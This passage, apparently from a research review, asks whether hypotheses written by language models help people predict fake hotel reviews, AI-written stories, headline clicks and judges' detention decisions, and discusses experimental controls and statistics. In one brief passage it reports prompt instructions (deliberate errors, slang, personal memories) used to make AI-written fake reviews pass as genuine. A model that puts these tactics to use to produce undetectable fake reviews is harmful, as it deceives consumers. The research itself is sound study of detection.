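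*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) warns against relying on language models as simulated participants to estimate the likely size of an effect when planning a study. When Claude Opus 5.5 imitated participants on the basis of interviews, it exaggerated effects so much that the sample sizes calculated from its results were 3 to 20 people per group, in studies where the real participants' results gave 21 to 145.

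### Did the content cause the gain?

Suppose the group given the hypotheses scores 7 points higher. Its members also had something to read, a reason to slow down and perhaps the impression that they had received expert help. Any of these might improve their answers, regardless of the hypotheses' content.

Expectations alone can change how people decide. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), people tried to tell letters apart, sometimes with supposed help from a sham AI. With the sham AI, they gathered information faster and changed their response style, even when the AI was described negatively.

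Psychologists who study mental training have faced this problem for years. *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?* argues that a control group has to match the treated group in everything, including how much people expect to improve, except the critical ingredient. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* reviewed 19 studies of computerized training for healthy older adults and found that 10 had no control group with a comparable activity. Nine of those 10 reported a positive effect. Only 4 of the 19 measured what participants expected.

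The equivalent here is a list of *placebo hypotheses*, which the comparison group reads. It matches the real list in length and tone, but its statements only sound plausible and don't predict the outcome, such as "the winning headline mentions a day of the week". The researchers should check on separate data that the placebo features are uninformative. They should also ask a separate group of people how helpful each list looks, because a placebo that nobody believes in doesn't equalize expectations. How helpful guidance seems can differ from how much it helps. In the study by Lai and colleagues, 90% of the people who received both guidelines and selected examples called the tutorial useful, more than in any other group, yet their accuracy was not significantly higher than that of the untrained group.

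A placebo list can also make people less accurate than they would be with no list, because they may give up a sound hunch to look for something irrelevant, such as the day of the week. Suppose accuracy is 62% with the real hypotheses, 55% with no list and 52% with placebos. Comparing only the real and placebo groups would suggest a 10-point benefit, but 3 of those points come from the harm done by the placebos. An experiment therefore needs a group with no list as well as a placebo group.

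*Reversed hypotheses* name the real features but swap the outcomes, so readers are told that headlines which withhold a key detail tend to lose. If people apply what they read, their accuracy should fall below the unaided baseline. If accuracy rises instead, the list probably helps by directing attention to the right features, and people judge the direction for themselves. If accuracy stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because readers may have rejected a claim that contradicts their experience.

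The groups should also spend the same amount of time on the task and get the same practice. In the study by Lai and colleagues, the untrained group went straight to the test, while most of the tutorial groups first judged ten practice reviews and saw the correct answers. That practice could have taught them something even without the model's highlights. Ai and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison in their trial on circuit faults, where people who learned alone worked through the same practice problems as the others and also got visual feedback. The groups with explanations still had an advantage, because their feedback included highlights that matched steps in the learned program.

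The hypotheses pass this part of the test if their readers beat both the group with no list and the placebo group by a margin the researchers chose before collecting the data.

### Did the content come from the predictor?

The hypotheses could pass that test without containing anything the predictor learned. The language model that writes them was trained on a lot of text about what makes people click, so when given a batch of successful headlines, it may write what it would have written without them. Some instructions encourage this. In ExperiGen, Sengupta and colleagues tell the model that proposes hypotheses to keep them "grounded in reasonable domain assumptions". That is sensible if the aim is to find true hypotheses, but it makes it harder to tell where they came from.

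An obvious control is a list of hypotheses that the same language model writes without seeing the data. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) has a suitable design. In one condition, a model reads a description of a benchmark for neural network designs and proposes hypotheses about which design changes improve accuracy. In the other, it also sees the results of 100 real experiments before proposing ten hypotheses in the same format. In a human experiment, one group would read the first list and another group would read the second.

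Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with a language model as the reader. When GPT-4o-mini had to pick the more persuasive of two texts, it was right 81% of the time with no hypotheses, 82% with hypotheses that HypoGeniC had drawn from data, and 86% with hypotheses written without data. On this task, the data-driven hypotheses added nothing to what the model could already supply. But when the task was to recognize AI-written stories, hypotheses drawn from data gave 69% accuracy on one set of stories, compared with 53% for hypotheses written without data.

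One can also make the comparison for each hypothesis separately. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, asked a language model why reviewers at academic conferences had scored one paper above another. They collected 5,000 hypotheses from the model without showing it any papers. They then had it compare pairs of papers and propose 20 hypotheses in four rounds, and counted how many of the 5,000 matched each one. Explanations such as theoretical rigour were common among the 5,000. Hypotheses about storytelling and how a paper relates to other literature were much rarer, although they explained more of the reviewers' scores when the model judged the pairs. Part of this pattern follows from the procedure, since in each round the model had to propose something different from its earlier, more obvious ideas. A match with the model's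 prior beliefs also doesn't prove that the data played no role, because those beliefs are sometimes right and a predictor can learn them too.

Another version keeps the headlines but shuffles the predictor's scores among them before the language model receives them. The model's input then includes the same headlines but doesn't show which ones the predictor scored highly. If people do as well with the resulting list as with the real one, there is no reason to credit the predictor for their performance. A list based on the actual click counts would show whether the predictor contributed anything beyond the data it learned from.

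### Moving towards the predictor's answers

Researchers can also look at which items people get right. If the hypotheses carry the predictor's knowledge, people who read them should come to agree with its answers on individual items, including its mistakes.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a measure of this kind, *error consistency*, to compare people with image-recognition networks. Two good judges agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure first works out how often they would agree by chance. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected agreement is

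$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and error consistency compares this with the observed agreement $c_{obs}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means both are right and wrong on the same items.

In the headline example, suppose the predictor gets 75 of 100 pairs right, and unaided people are right on 55% of those 75 and 55% of the other 25. Their error consistency with the predictor is 0. With the hypotheses, their accuracy rises to 68% on the 75 pairs and falls to 44% on the 25. They are now right on 51 + 11 = 62 pairs and agree with the predictor on 51 + 14 = 65. They would agree on 56 by chance, so error consistency is 0.09/0.44, or about 0.20. The fall on the 25 pairs is more informative than the rise on the 75, because extra effort or attention should have improved accuracy on both sets.

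Biederman and Shiffrar found such a shift in their chick study. They calculated how often novices and professionals classified each picture correctly. The correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards, so novices were now making mistakes on largely the same pictures as professionals.

Shared errors still don't prove that the knowledge came from a particular source. In at least one of the pictures, poor reproduction made a concave shape look convex, which would mislead anyone who used the right rule, wherever they had learned it. The professionals also spoke of matching birds to a large number of "types", and none of them remembered learning from a simple diagram. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary, but not sufficient, for two judges to share a strategy. They also found that different image networks made very similar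 errors, more similar than those of any two people. Readers whose mistakes become more like one network's may therefore be picking up mistakes common to many networks trained on similar data.

### Swapping the explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a control that deals with this problem more directly. They asked 18 language models questions such as whether a certain patient had heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. A second language model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers divided the rise in accuracy by the gap between the unaided score and 100%. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of this gap, depending on the model. By the same measure, the headline readers' 7-point gain would be 7/45,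 or 16%.

Any sensible explanation might have helped the reader, though, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Across five families of models, the average gain was 30% to 36% with the model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with the replacements, or about nine-tenths as large. The advantage of the original explanations was small, between 1.7 and 4.3 points, but statistically significant in every family.

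Much of what helped the readers was therefore not specific to the model they were predicting. One likely reason is that, without an explanation, they too often expected the answer to change from one patient to the next. The explanations reduced these false alarms by a third to a half. Without the swap, researchers could easily have mistaken this improvement for insight into the model.

The readers in this study were language models that predicted other models rather than events in the world. For a human experiment on headlines, researchers could train a second predictor that is about as accurate as the first but learned from different data or in a different way. They would use the same method to extract a list of hypotheses from each predictor, then give each list to a different group of people. If the lists carry knowledge specific to their predictors, each group's answers should lean towards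 those of the predictor its list came from.

Such a difference may take a large experiment to detect. If unaided accuracy is about 70%, an advantage of 4.3 points on the scale that Mayne and colleagues use amounts to only 1.3 points of accuracy. By the earlier calculation, detecting that would take more than 1,600 people per group. Testing people mainly on pairs where the two predictors disagree would be more efficient, since on all other pairs both lists should steer readers toward the same answer.

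### What a null result can show

A statistically insignificant difference doesn't by itself show that the hypotheses are useless. Suppose people with the hypotheses score 1 percentage point higher than people without them. With 112 equally skilled people per group answering 14 questions each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to 4.5 points, so the result is compatible with a real gain of 4 points.

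To show that any effect is too small to matter, researchers can use an *equivalence test*. They choose a margin in advance, the smallest effect that would matter, and check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that distance of zero in both directions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* used a margin of 0.2 standard deviations to test whether simulated effects matched real ones. In the headline example, the 90% interval runs from about −2 to 4 points, so researchers could rule out an effect of 5 points but not one of 3. If the true gain is zero, a study with about 122 people per group has an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 5 points, again assuming equal skill.

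Even then, the conclusion applies only to one list in one format, one kind of reader and a given amount of study time. The list could still contain what the predictor knows, because readers may have already known it or been unable to apply it.

A null result is more informative if the experiment includes some form of help that ought to work. The trial by Ai and colleagues compared 40 people who learned alone with 62 who read machine-written explanations. Groups of that size have 80% power only for a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even the experts' explanations made no significant difference overall, so it is unclear whether the trial could have detected the effect of a good explanation. On fake hotel reviews, the red and green highlights that Lai and colleagues tested raised accuracy by about 10 points. If a list of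 hypotheses produces no gain under similar conditions, the reason can't be that people are unable to improve at the task.

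## Do people spot fake reviews and AI-written text better with the hypotheses?

People spotted both better with the hypotheses in an experiment by Liu and colleagues. Those who could see three machine-generated hypotheses correctly judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake 64.58% of the time, compared with 57.14% for people without them. When the task was to tell whether a person or a GPT model had written a story, accuracy was 73.05% with hypotheses and 58.86% without. They posted the work in 2024 and published it in 2025 with the Association for Computational Linguistics. They describe it as the first human evaluation of whether hypotheses from language models help people make decisions.

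### Generating the hypotheses

In this study, a language model writes hypotheses directly from labelled examples, and there is no separate trained predictor whose knowledge they are meant to express. The experiment can therefore show whether people can use such hypotheses, but not whether the hypotheses carry what a particular predictor has learned.

The basic procedure is HypoGeniC, the method that Movva and colleagues compared with their own. It uses 200 labelled texts. A language model first reads ten of them and proposes hypotheses about what separates the two kinds of text. It then goes through the texts one at a time and makes a separate prediction with each of the ten highest-ranked hypotheses. If enough of these predictions are wrong, the text joins a pool of failures. When the pool holds ten texts, the model reads them and writes new hypotheses to explain them. The procedure keeps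 the best 20 of the old and new hypotheses, empties the pool and continues through the texts.

The ranking uses the score

$$r(h) = \text{Acc}(h) + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_h}}$$

where Acc(*h*) is the share of texts that the model has classified correctly with hypothesis *h*, $n_h$ is the number of texts it has tried *h* on, and *t* is the number of texts processed so far. The second term is a bonus for hypotheses with a short record. After 100 texts, a hypothesis that was right on 70 out of 100 scores about 0.81, while a newer one that was right on 12 out of 20 scores 0.84. Without the bonus, new hypotheses would often lose their place before the model had tried them on many texts.

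Liu and colleagues added published research to this procedure. They collected up to ten papers on each task and had a language model summarize the findings. Whenever HypoGeniC produced new hypotheses, a model revised them six times, alternating between the failed examples and the summaries. One revised hypothesis combined the papers' idea that fake reviews may sound too promotional with a pattern in the data, that genuine reviews mention both good and bad points. It also gave examples, such as a guest who praises the location but complains about the air conditioning. Liu and colleagues then removed near-duplicates and filled a bank of 20 with up to ten of these revised hypotheses and others that a model had written from the papers alone.

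Twenty hypotheses are a lot for a person to apply, so participants saw three. Liu and colleagues looked for the hypotheses whose removal lowered accuracy the most when a language model classified texts with the whole bank and then with one hypothesis missing. They also report using "subjective judgment". Removal is a sensible test of which hypotheses the model needs, but people may need different ones. A hypothesis can score well even if most people already apply it without help, and a useful one can score badly if another in the bank is nearly the same.

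| Task | Hypothesis, in paraphrase | How often people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | AI uses elaborate description to create atmosphere, while people write more plainly | 39% |
| Stories | People make slips and have quirks of grammar and punctuation, while AI is more correct | 35% |
| Stories | People write conversationally, while AI is more formal and uses fewer idioms | 45% |
| Reviews | Genuine reviews give good and bad points with specific examples, while fake ones are extreme | 50% |
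| Reviews | Genuine reviews mention particular dates or circumstances | 34% |
| Reviews | Genuine reviews describe the room and atmosphere in sensory detail | 46% |

The percentages are self-reported. After each answer, participants ticked the hypotheses they had used, and they could tick more than one. They ticked none for 4% of the stories and 7.5% of the reviews.

### The experiment

Liu and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to work with or without the hypotheses. Each person judged 14 texts and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Pay averaged $12 an hour, and a session took about 25 minutes.

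The paper's appendix lists 30 recruits with hypotheses and 30 without, but the accuracy figures suggest that each task had its own 60. After exclusions, 25 people remained in the group without hypotheses and 22 in the group with them. At 14 answers per person, these counts fit the story results exactly, since 206 correct answers out of 350 is 58.86% and 225 out of 308 is 73.05%. They don't fit the review results, because no whole number of correct answers out of 308 gives 64.58%. That figure matches 217 out of 336, which means 24 people.

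Among the people who finished in time, five with hypotheses and one without were excluded for failing the attention checks. If those six were careless and would have scored 50%, including them would have lowered the average story scores to about 68.8% with hypotheses and 58.5% without. The gain would then be about 10 points instead of 14. This is still sizeable, but almost a third of the measured effect could depend on who was excluded.

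The p-values are 0.04 for reviews and 0.01 for stories. If the tests were two-sided, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0 to 15 points for reviews and 4 to 25 points for stories. The evidence that the hypotheses helped is stronger for stories than for reviews, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain in both cases.

There was no placebo group, so attention and effort may explain part of either gain. Only one group had to tick the hypotheses after every answer, which makes this more likely because it gave them a reason to reread the text and justify their choice. The hypotheses also stayed in view throughout, so the result doesn't show that people learned them.

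The hypotheses may not have been new to the participants. In a separate survey, people read summaries of what researchers already knew about fake reviews and rated hypotheses on five-point scales. Hypotheses that combined papers and data averaged 4.2 for both clarity and plausibility but only 2.9 for novelty. Hypotheses from Google's NotebookLM, a research assistant given only the papers, averaged 3.0 for novelty, but GPT-4o-mini classified reviews at close to chance when it used them. In another survey, with ten people per task, participants compared hypotheses from papers with hypotheses from data. They judged that 84% of the hypotheses about reviews and 80% of those about AI-written text added something to the other set. The prediction experiment did not compare the two sources, and Liu and colleagues say it was too small to distinguish even between their own methods.

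### How much of the gap did people close?

Calculating the share of the gap closed requires a predictor's accuracy, and this study offers several candidate predictors. An obvious one is a language model that uses the same kind of 20-hypothesis bank. Liu and colleagues tested two, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, each with a bank it had generated itself. For reviews, another option is an ordinary classifier, which learns from labelled examples and uses no hypotheses. Lai and colleagues trained two on the Chicago hotel reviews, their linear model and BERT, a neural network that Google had already trained on a large amount of text.

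| Benchmark | Its accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviews (people: 57.1% to 64.6%)** | | |
| GPT-4o-mini with 20 hypotheses | 70.8% | 55% |
| Linear model | 86.3% | 26% |
| BERT | 90.9% | 22% |
| **Stories (people: 58.9% to 73.1%)** | | |
| GPT-4o-mini with 20 hypotheses | 55.0% | no gap to close |
| Llama with 20 hypotheses | 74.0% | 94% |
| Llama with HypoGeniC hypotheses only | 80.7% | 65% |

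For reviews, the same 7.4-point gain closes either about half of the gap or less than a quarter. For stories, GPT-4o-mini with its 20 hypotheses was less accurate than people with none, so the formula's denominator would be negative. People with three hypotheses were 18 points more accurate than GPT-4o-mini.

All of these shares are rough, because people and machines took different tests and because the human gain is uncertain. People had three hypotheses and 14 texts each, while the language models had 20 hypotheses and a different sample of texts. On the reviews, a human gain of 0 to 15 points would close between none and about half of the gap to the linear model.

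The language models' accuracy is unstable. When Liu and colleagues swapped the best lists between the two models, accuracy on GPT-written stories depended on which model read the list and hardly at all on which had written it. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.3% with either list, while Llama scored 80.7% with its own and 81.7% with GPT-4o-mini's. With one of the methods that combine papers and data, paraphrasing the prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on these stories from 57.3% to 84.7%. Most changes of wording had much smaller effects, but this increase is about twice as large as the human gain. A single machine score on the story task is therefore a poor measure of how much information a list contains.

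### Fake reviews before language models

Researchers had been trying for years to help people spot fake reviews. The task dates back to 2011, when Ott, Choi and colleagues needed reviews they could be certain were fake for *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They paid online workers a dollar each to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and write a glowing review as if they were guests. They matched the resulting 400 fake reviews of 20 Chicago hotels with 400 genuine five-star reviews from TripAdvisor. Later work added negative reviews and brought the total to 1,600.

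Three students each judged 160 of the reviews and were right 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of the time. Only the best did significantly better than chance. The students were too trusting, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake, when half were. When Ott and colleagues told judges the true proportion in advance, accuracy stayed about the same. The best linear classifier, which used word pairs and counts of psychologically meaningful words, was right 89.8% of the time.

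The students had no access to what the classifier had learned. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested several kinds of help on the enlarged collection, with 80 people in each group. People without help were right 51.1% of the time, compared with 87% for a linear model. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model, without showing whether they suggested a fake or genuine review, helped only slightly.

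Lai and Tan also showed some groups the model's answer for every review. Anyone who copied it would have scored about 87%, but people who saw the answers averaged 61.9%, which closes only 30% of the gap. People who were also told that the model was about 87% accurate reached 74.6%. If a list of hypotheses closes little of the gap, that is weak evidence that the list contains little knowledge, because people can leave most of the gap open even when they see the model's answers.

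One comparison used highlights on random words as a placebo. People followed the model's answer 78.7% of the time when the highlights marked words important to the model and 73.4% of the time when they marked random words. Even the random highlights made people significantly more willing to follow the model than no highlights did.

### Tutorials from a trained model

The tutorials that Lai and colleagues tested in 2020 come closer than Liu and colleagues' experiment to teaching people what a predictor has learned. In one tutorial, people saw a list of six guidelines for at least 30 seconds. Lai and colleagues took the guidelines from papers that had analyzed linear classifiers of fake reviews. According to the list, fake reviews contain more about things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, and more emotional words, verbs and superlatives, while genuine reviews contain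 more sensory and concrete detail, especially about the room's layout.

A list of guidelines compiled from papers, rather than directly from the model, can fail to match the model. According to one guideline, fake reviews contain more pre-determiners, words like "such" in "such a lovely room". But in a classifier that Ott and colleagues built from parts of speech, these words had a small weight toward genuine reviews. The tutorials were based on a different classifier, so the guideline may still be right for the enlarged collection, but nobody can tell from the list alone.

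The other tutorials used ten practice reviews, shown with the answers and the model's highlights. In the first experiment, participants then took the test without any help. The published paper rounds most of the results, but Lai's doctoral thesis, *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (2022), gives exact figures.

| Tutorial | Accuracy without help during the test |
|---|---|
| None | 54.6% |
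| Guidelines | 60.4% |
| Ten random examples | 60.9% |
| Ten examples chosen to cover the model's important words | 57.8% |
| Ten examples chosen to repeat those words at intervals | 57.9% |
| Guidelines and the repeating examples | 59.2% |

The guidelines raised accuracy by 5.8 points and closed 18% of the gap to the linear model. This earlier result is the nearest thing to a check on Liu and colleagues' review result. It comes from groups of 80 people, compared with about 25 in their study, and the two lists overlap a good deal. Both include the claims that fake reviews are more extreme and genuine ones more concrete. The gain is close to their 7.4 points, which makes it fairly credible that a short list of this kind improves accuracy on these reviews by several points. The two results also suggest that most of the benefit on this task was available from research papers before any language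 model wrote hypotheses about it.

People who read the guidelines did no better than people who studied ten random examples with answers and highlights. Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires an explanation to help people more than studying the data does, and on these figures the guidelines did not meet it. The comparison doesn't fully separate explanation from data, because the examples included the model's highlights and the people who read guidelines had no practice.

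In a small pilot study, 16 graduate students thought aloud as they worked. All eight who had seen the guidelines remembered a couple of them and used them. Of the 12 who had seen selected examples, seven just memorized words or matched patterns. One of the words was "Chicago", which does point to a fake review in this collection, probably because people who imagine a stay name the city instead of particular places. All 12 were confused about why the model had marked certain words, and they made up reasons to help themselves remember. One student decided that nobody would take the time to write a genuine review of more than five lines.

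### What remains when the help goes away

In the second experiment, everyone first went through the combined tutorial of guidelines and examples. Red and green highlights during the test then raised accuracy from 60.4% to 70.7%. Accuracy was 72.3% after adding the model's answer and 70.5% after adding a button that displayed the guidelines again, so showing the guidelines again had no visible benefit once people could see the model's assessment of each review.

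Very few people did better than the model. Lai and colleagues compared each person's score with the model's on the same 20 reviews. In the first experiment, 2 of 480 people scored higher than the model. In the second, 26 of the 320 people who saw red and green highlights did.

A third experiment gave everyone highlights during the test and varied whether they had first studied the examples that repeat important words. With highlights from the linear model, that tutorial raised accuracy by 8.7 points, from 64.1% to 72.8%. In the first experiment, where the highlights disappeared before the test, people who had studied examples chosen in the same way scored only 3.3 points higher than the untrained group, which was not a significant difference. Comparing two separate experiments is only suggestive, but much of what people learned from the examples seems to have been how to read the highlights,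 which doesn't help once the highlights are gone.

The third experiment also found that people can do worse with help from a more accurate model. BERT is almost 5 points more accurate than the linear model on this task, but when both the tutorial and the highlights came from BERT, people reached at most 64.9% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for the linear model. They reached 64.9% with LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model with a simple one around each text. Highlights based on BERT's attention weights led to 58.2%, but those weights are never negative, so the highlights could not show which answer a word supported.

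| Source of the highlights | Without tutorial | With tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT, through LIME | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| BERT, through attention weights | 54.1% | 58.2% |

People took the test without help straight after the tutorial, in a session of about half an hour, so the 5.8-point gain from the guidelines reflects what they could still use a few minutes later. None of these experiments tested anyone again after a day or a week, so how long the improvement lasts is unknown. For stories, Liu and colleagues never took the hypotheses away, so we don't know whether the improvement would last even a few minutes without them.

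### Later work on the same tasks

Liu and colleagues called their human study a proof of concept and asked for larger ones. In 2026, Sengupta and colleagues ran ExperiGen on the same tasks, detecting fake hotel reviews and AI-written stories, but compared methods by how many statistically valid hypotheses they found. ExperiGen found the most at every dataset size, and the computation it needed grew much more slowly than HypoGeniC's. These results show progress in generating hypotheses, but not whether a person who reads them would classify more texts correctly.

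Meanwhile, fake reviews have become harder to recognize. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that people and machines could not distinguish AI-written fake product reviews from real ones. The prompts included instructions to use a casual tone, slang and idioms, to make an average of five mistakes in every ten reviews, to put minor criticisms in four-star reviews, and to add touches of personal memory. Several of these features count as signs of a human writer or a genuine guest in the hypotheses of Liu and colleagues. A reader who had learned those hypotheses well could easily become more confident that such a review was real.

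## Do people judge headlines and images better with the hypotheses?

Researchers have hypotheses about which headlines readers click and which defendants judges jail, but apparently no published experiment has had people read such hypotheses and then judge new headline pairs or new photographs. Existing evidence covers only parts of that experiment. For headlines, there are surveys of people without any help and accurate models to compare them with. For images, there is a detailed study in which people named what a network had learned about faces, and a small test of whether people can recognize a sign that a network found in tumours.

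### Upworthy's headline tests

Movva and colleagues' headlines came from Upworthy tests in which visitors saw a headline, sometimes with a picture, but couldn't read the article until they clicked, so the article could not give one headline an advantage over another. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) describes an archive of 32,487 such tests from January 2013 to April 2015. Some of them compared pictures, but researchers can't recover the pictures from the archive, so it can't be used for an experiment on headlines and images together. Ye and colleagues kept the 17,681 tests that compared headlines, with 77,245 headlines and 3.7 million clicks.

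One test compared three headlines for a story about fracking in New York. A plain one about the state's last chance to save its water supply got 15 clicks from 2,675 views. A second, which promised to show readers how to help in under five minutes, got 19 from 2,639. A third, which cast Yoko Ono as the last obstacle to fracking, got 34 from 2,734. The Yoko Ono headline clearly beat the plain one. Its lead over the second headline also looks large, but narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

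This is a common problem in the archive, because the average headline got only about 48 clicks. The tests contain at least 140,000 pairs of rival headlines, and Ye and colleagues found a significant difference in 39,158. An experiment on human prediction should use pairs with a significant difference, because in the others the winner may have won by chance. Up to about 5,000 of the 39,158 could have passed a 5% test without any real difference, so even a perfect forecaster would not score 100%.

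Tests created between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014 also need to be left out, because a 2024 correction to the archive reported a flaw in their randomization. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) excludes them for this reason.

### What students preferred

Ye and colleagues ran two surveys to test whether ordinary readers can tell which of two headlines will do better. The respondents were undergraduates at a large public university, and each saw 20 pairs.

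| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 202 | 339 |
| Answers received | 3,809 | 4,571 |
| Pairs with a significant difference | 3,000 | the same 3,000 |
| Pairs without one | 500 | none |
| "Both equally good" allowed | yes | no |
| Attention checks | none | two |
| Chose the headline with more clicks | 45.22% | 51.58% |

Chance is 50%. The percentages cover only pairs with a significant difference, and the first percentage also excludes answers of "both equally good". Students who read the news every day did no better than those who never read it.

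These figures are not a reliable unaided baseline for headlines, because the survey asked students which headline they found more attractive, not which got more clicks, and told them that there were no right or wrong answers. A student who dislikes clickbait and always chose the more sober headline followed the instructions but may have scored well below 50%. People who are asked to predict clicks, and who earn a bonus for being right, might do considerably better.

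Ye and colleagues report that neither result differs significantly from 50%, but this is doubtful for the first survey. If all 3,809 answers counted and were independent, 45.22% would be almost six standard errors below 50%. Fewer answers counted, and answers from the same student are not independent, but even half as many independent answers would put the result about four standard errors below. The students in the first survey may really have tended to choose the losing headlines. Those in the second, who chose from the same 3,000 pairs, picked the winning headlines slightly more often, so the answer options or the attention checks may have affected the results.

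The wording of the question could easily spoil a test of hypotheses. Suppose a test asks two groups which headline they prefer, but one group first reads a list that begins "the winning headline withholds a key detail". That group now knows the task is about what other readers clicked, and might do better for that reason alone, even if the list is useless. The test therefore has to ask both groups, including the baseline group that sees no list, to predict which headline got more clicks.

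### How well models pick the winner

Models have become much better at this task. Jung and An asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model with freely available weights, which headline in each pair it would click. It chose the winner in 53.7% of pairs, not far from the students' result. They then trained the same model on click records from before October 2014 and evaluated it on 2,892 pairs from later tests.

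| Method | Winners chosen correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Simple classifier using words and word pairs | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier using embeddings | about 75% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on each headline's share of clicks | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on counts of views and clicks | 87.4% |

The trained model's knowledge would be worth putting into words. The model gained more than 30 points from the click data and is well ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model in general, which had only its prior knowledge of headlines to draw on.

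The untrained model favoured headlines that ask a question, although questions lower the number of clicks. Jung and An illustrate this with two headlines for an article about whether Batman has post-traumatic stress disorder. The losing headline named Batman and ended with a question, and 0.27% of viewers clicked it. The winner mentioned only "this superhero", and 1.20% clicked. Both Claude Opus 5.5 and the untrained Qwen3-8B chose the loser. Movva and colleagues had also found with their method that direct questions go with fewer clicks. If people also favour headlines with questions, this hypothesis would be a good one to teach, because it would correct an error they already make.

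The students' 51.58% and the trained model's 87.4% are not directly comparable because they come from different pairs. The students judged a random sample of the pairs with a significant difference, while Jung and An used only the most clearly separated pair from each test. The model's accuracy also depends heavily on the task. When it had to find the most-clicked headline among all the headlines in a test, it was right only 47.0% of the time. To estimate the gap, people and the model would have to judge the same pairs. Still, there is probably much more room for improvement here than with fake hotel reviews, where people without help were already somewhat above chance and the linear model was right 86% of the time.

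Existing lists of hypotheses also cover a smaller share of what the better models can predict. The 20 headline hypotheses that Movva and colleagues extracted covered around 70% of an embedding-based predictor's advantage over chance. In Jung and An's test, a classifier of that type had only about two-thirds of the best model's advantage. If the two sets of headlines are roughly comparable, the 20 hypotheses cover a little under half of the best model's advantage.

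### Hypotheses for readers and for writers

Sengupta and colleagues give two examples of hypotheses about Upworthy headlines from their system, ExperiGen. One is that headlines with a cause-and-effect structure, such as those starting with "Why", are more engaging because they promise an explanation. The other is that words like "secret" and "shocking" help a headline win because they make readers curious.

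Someone who had learned both hypotheses could still be unable to choose between two headlines, because the list has no rule for which hypothesis takes priority. In the pair that illustrates the cause-and-effect hypothesis, one headline is about why there are so many blue dots on a map. In the other, the writer loved the pretty dots until a closer look made them feel sick. The first contains "Why" and promises an explanation. The second contains none of the listed words, but it surely makes a reader curious.

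ExperiGen has also produced hypotheses about images of page layouts, for instance that layouts with balanced spacing and margins are more likely to be real, and that people prefer centred layouts to asymmetrical ones. Either set could be used unchanged in an experiment with human readers, but Sengupta and colleagues do not appear to have run one.

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, at Yale, used validated hypotheses about headlines to improve a language model that writes headlines, and about 150 people judged what it wrote. Only the model learned from the hypotheses, and the people did not have to forecast which of two existing headlines had won. A favourable verdict would show that the hypotheses help a machine write, which is useful to a publisher, but not that an editor who read the same hypotheses could predict clicks any better. The student surveys also show that people's opinions of headlines are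 not a safe substitute for clicks.

### A network that predicts judges

The research on images comes closer to a test of teaching, mainly in Ludwig and Mullainathan's mug-shot study, *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). Judges in the study detained 23.3% of defendants. A network given only the mug shot predicted these decisions with an AUC of 0.625, compared with 0.780 for a model that also had the charges, the criminal record and other administrative data. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of detention 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The network uses the face to predict the judge's decision, not whether the defendant will commit a crime.

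Ludwig and Mullainathan needed a way to show people what the network had learned. A common method, the saliency map, highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. When they tried it on a network that predicts age, it highlighted almost the whole face. Even a sharper map would not show the direction of an effect, which a usable hypothesis has to include. A map might show that whiskers matter for telling cats from dogs, but not whether longer whiskers make an animal look more like a cat.

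So they changed the face instead. In the notation of Dell and Rambachan, each step is

$$z' = z + \eta\,\nabla r(g(z))$$

Here *z* is a list of numbers that describes a face, *g* is a generator that turns the list into a picture, and *r* is the network's predicted risk of detention. The gradient ∇ gives the change in *z* that raises this risk fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The generator is essential because when Ludwig and Mullainathan changed the pixels directly, the prediction changed but the picture stopped looking like a real face. In one of their examples with the generator, a man's predicted risk rises from 13% to 41% over a series of small steps, and the picture remains recognizable as a person throughout.

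They asked paid participants who knew nothing about the project to interpret the altered faces, instead of doing it themselves. They point out that researchers who look at such images may see whatever they expect, as people do with inkblots.

### Learning from altered faces

Fifty-four people each saw 50 pairs of altered faces and guessed which of the two was more likely to be detained. They earned money for correct answers and learned after each pair whether they were right. At first they did little better than chance. After 20 pairs their accuracy had risen by more than 10 percentage points, and after 30 it had reached 67%.

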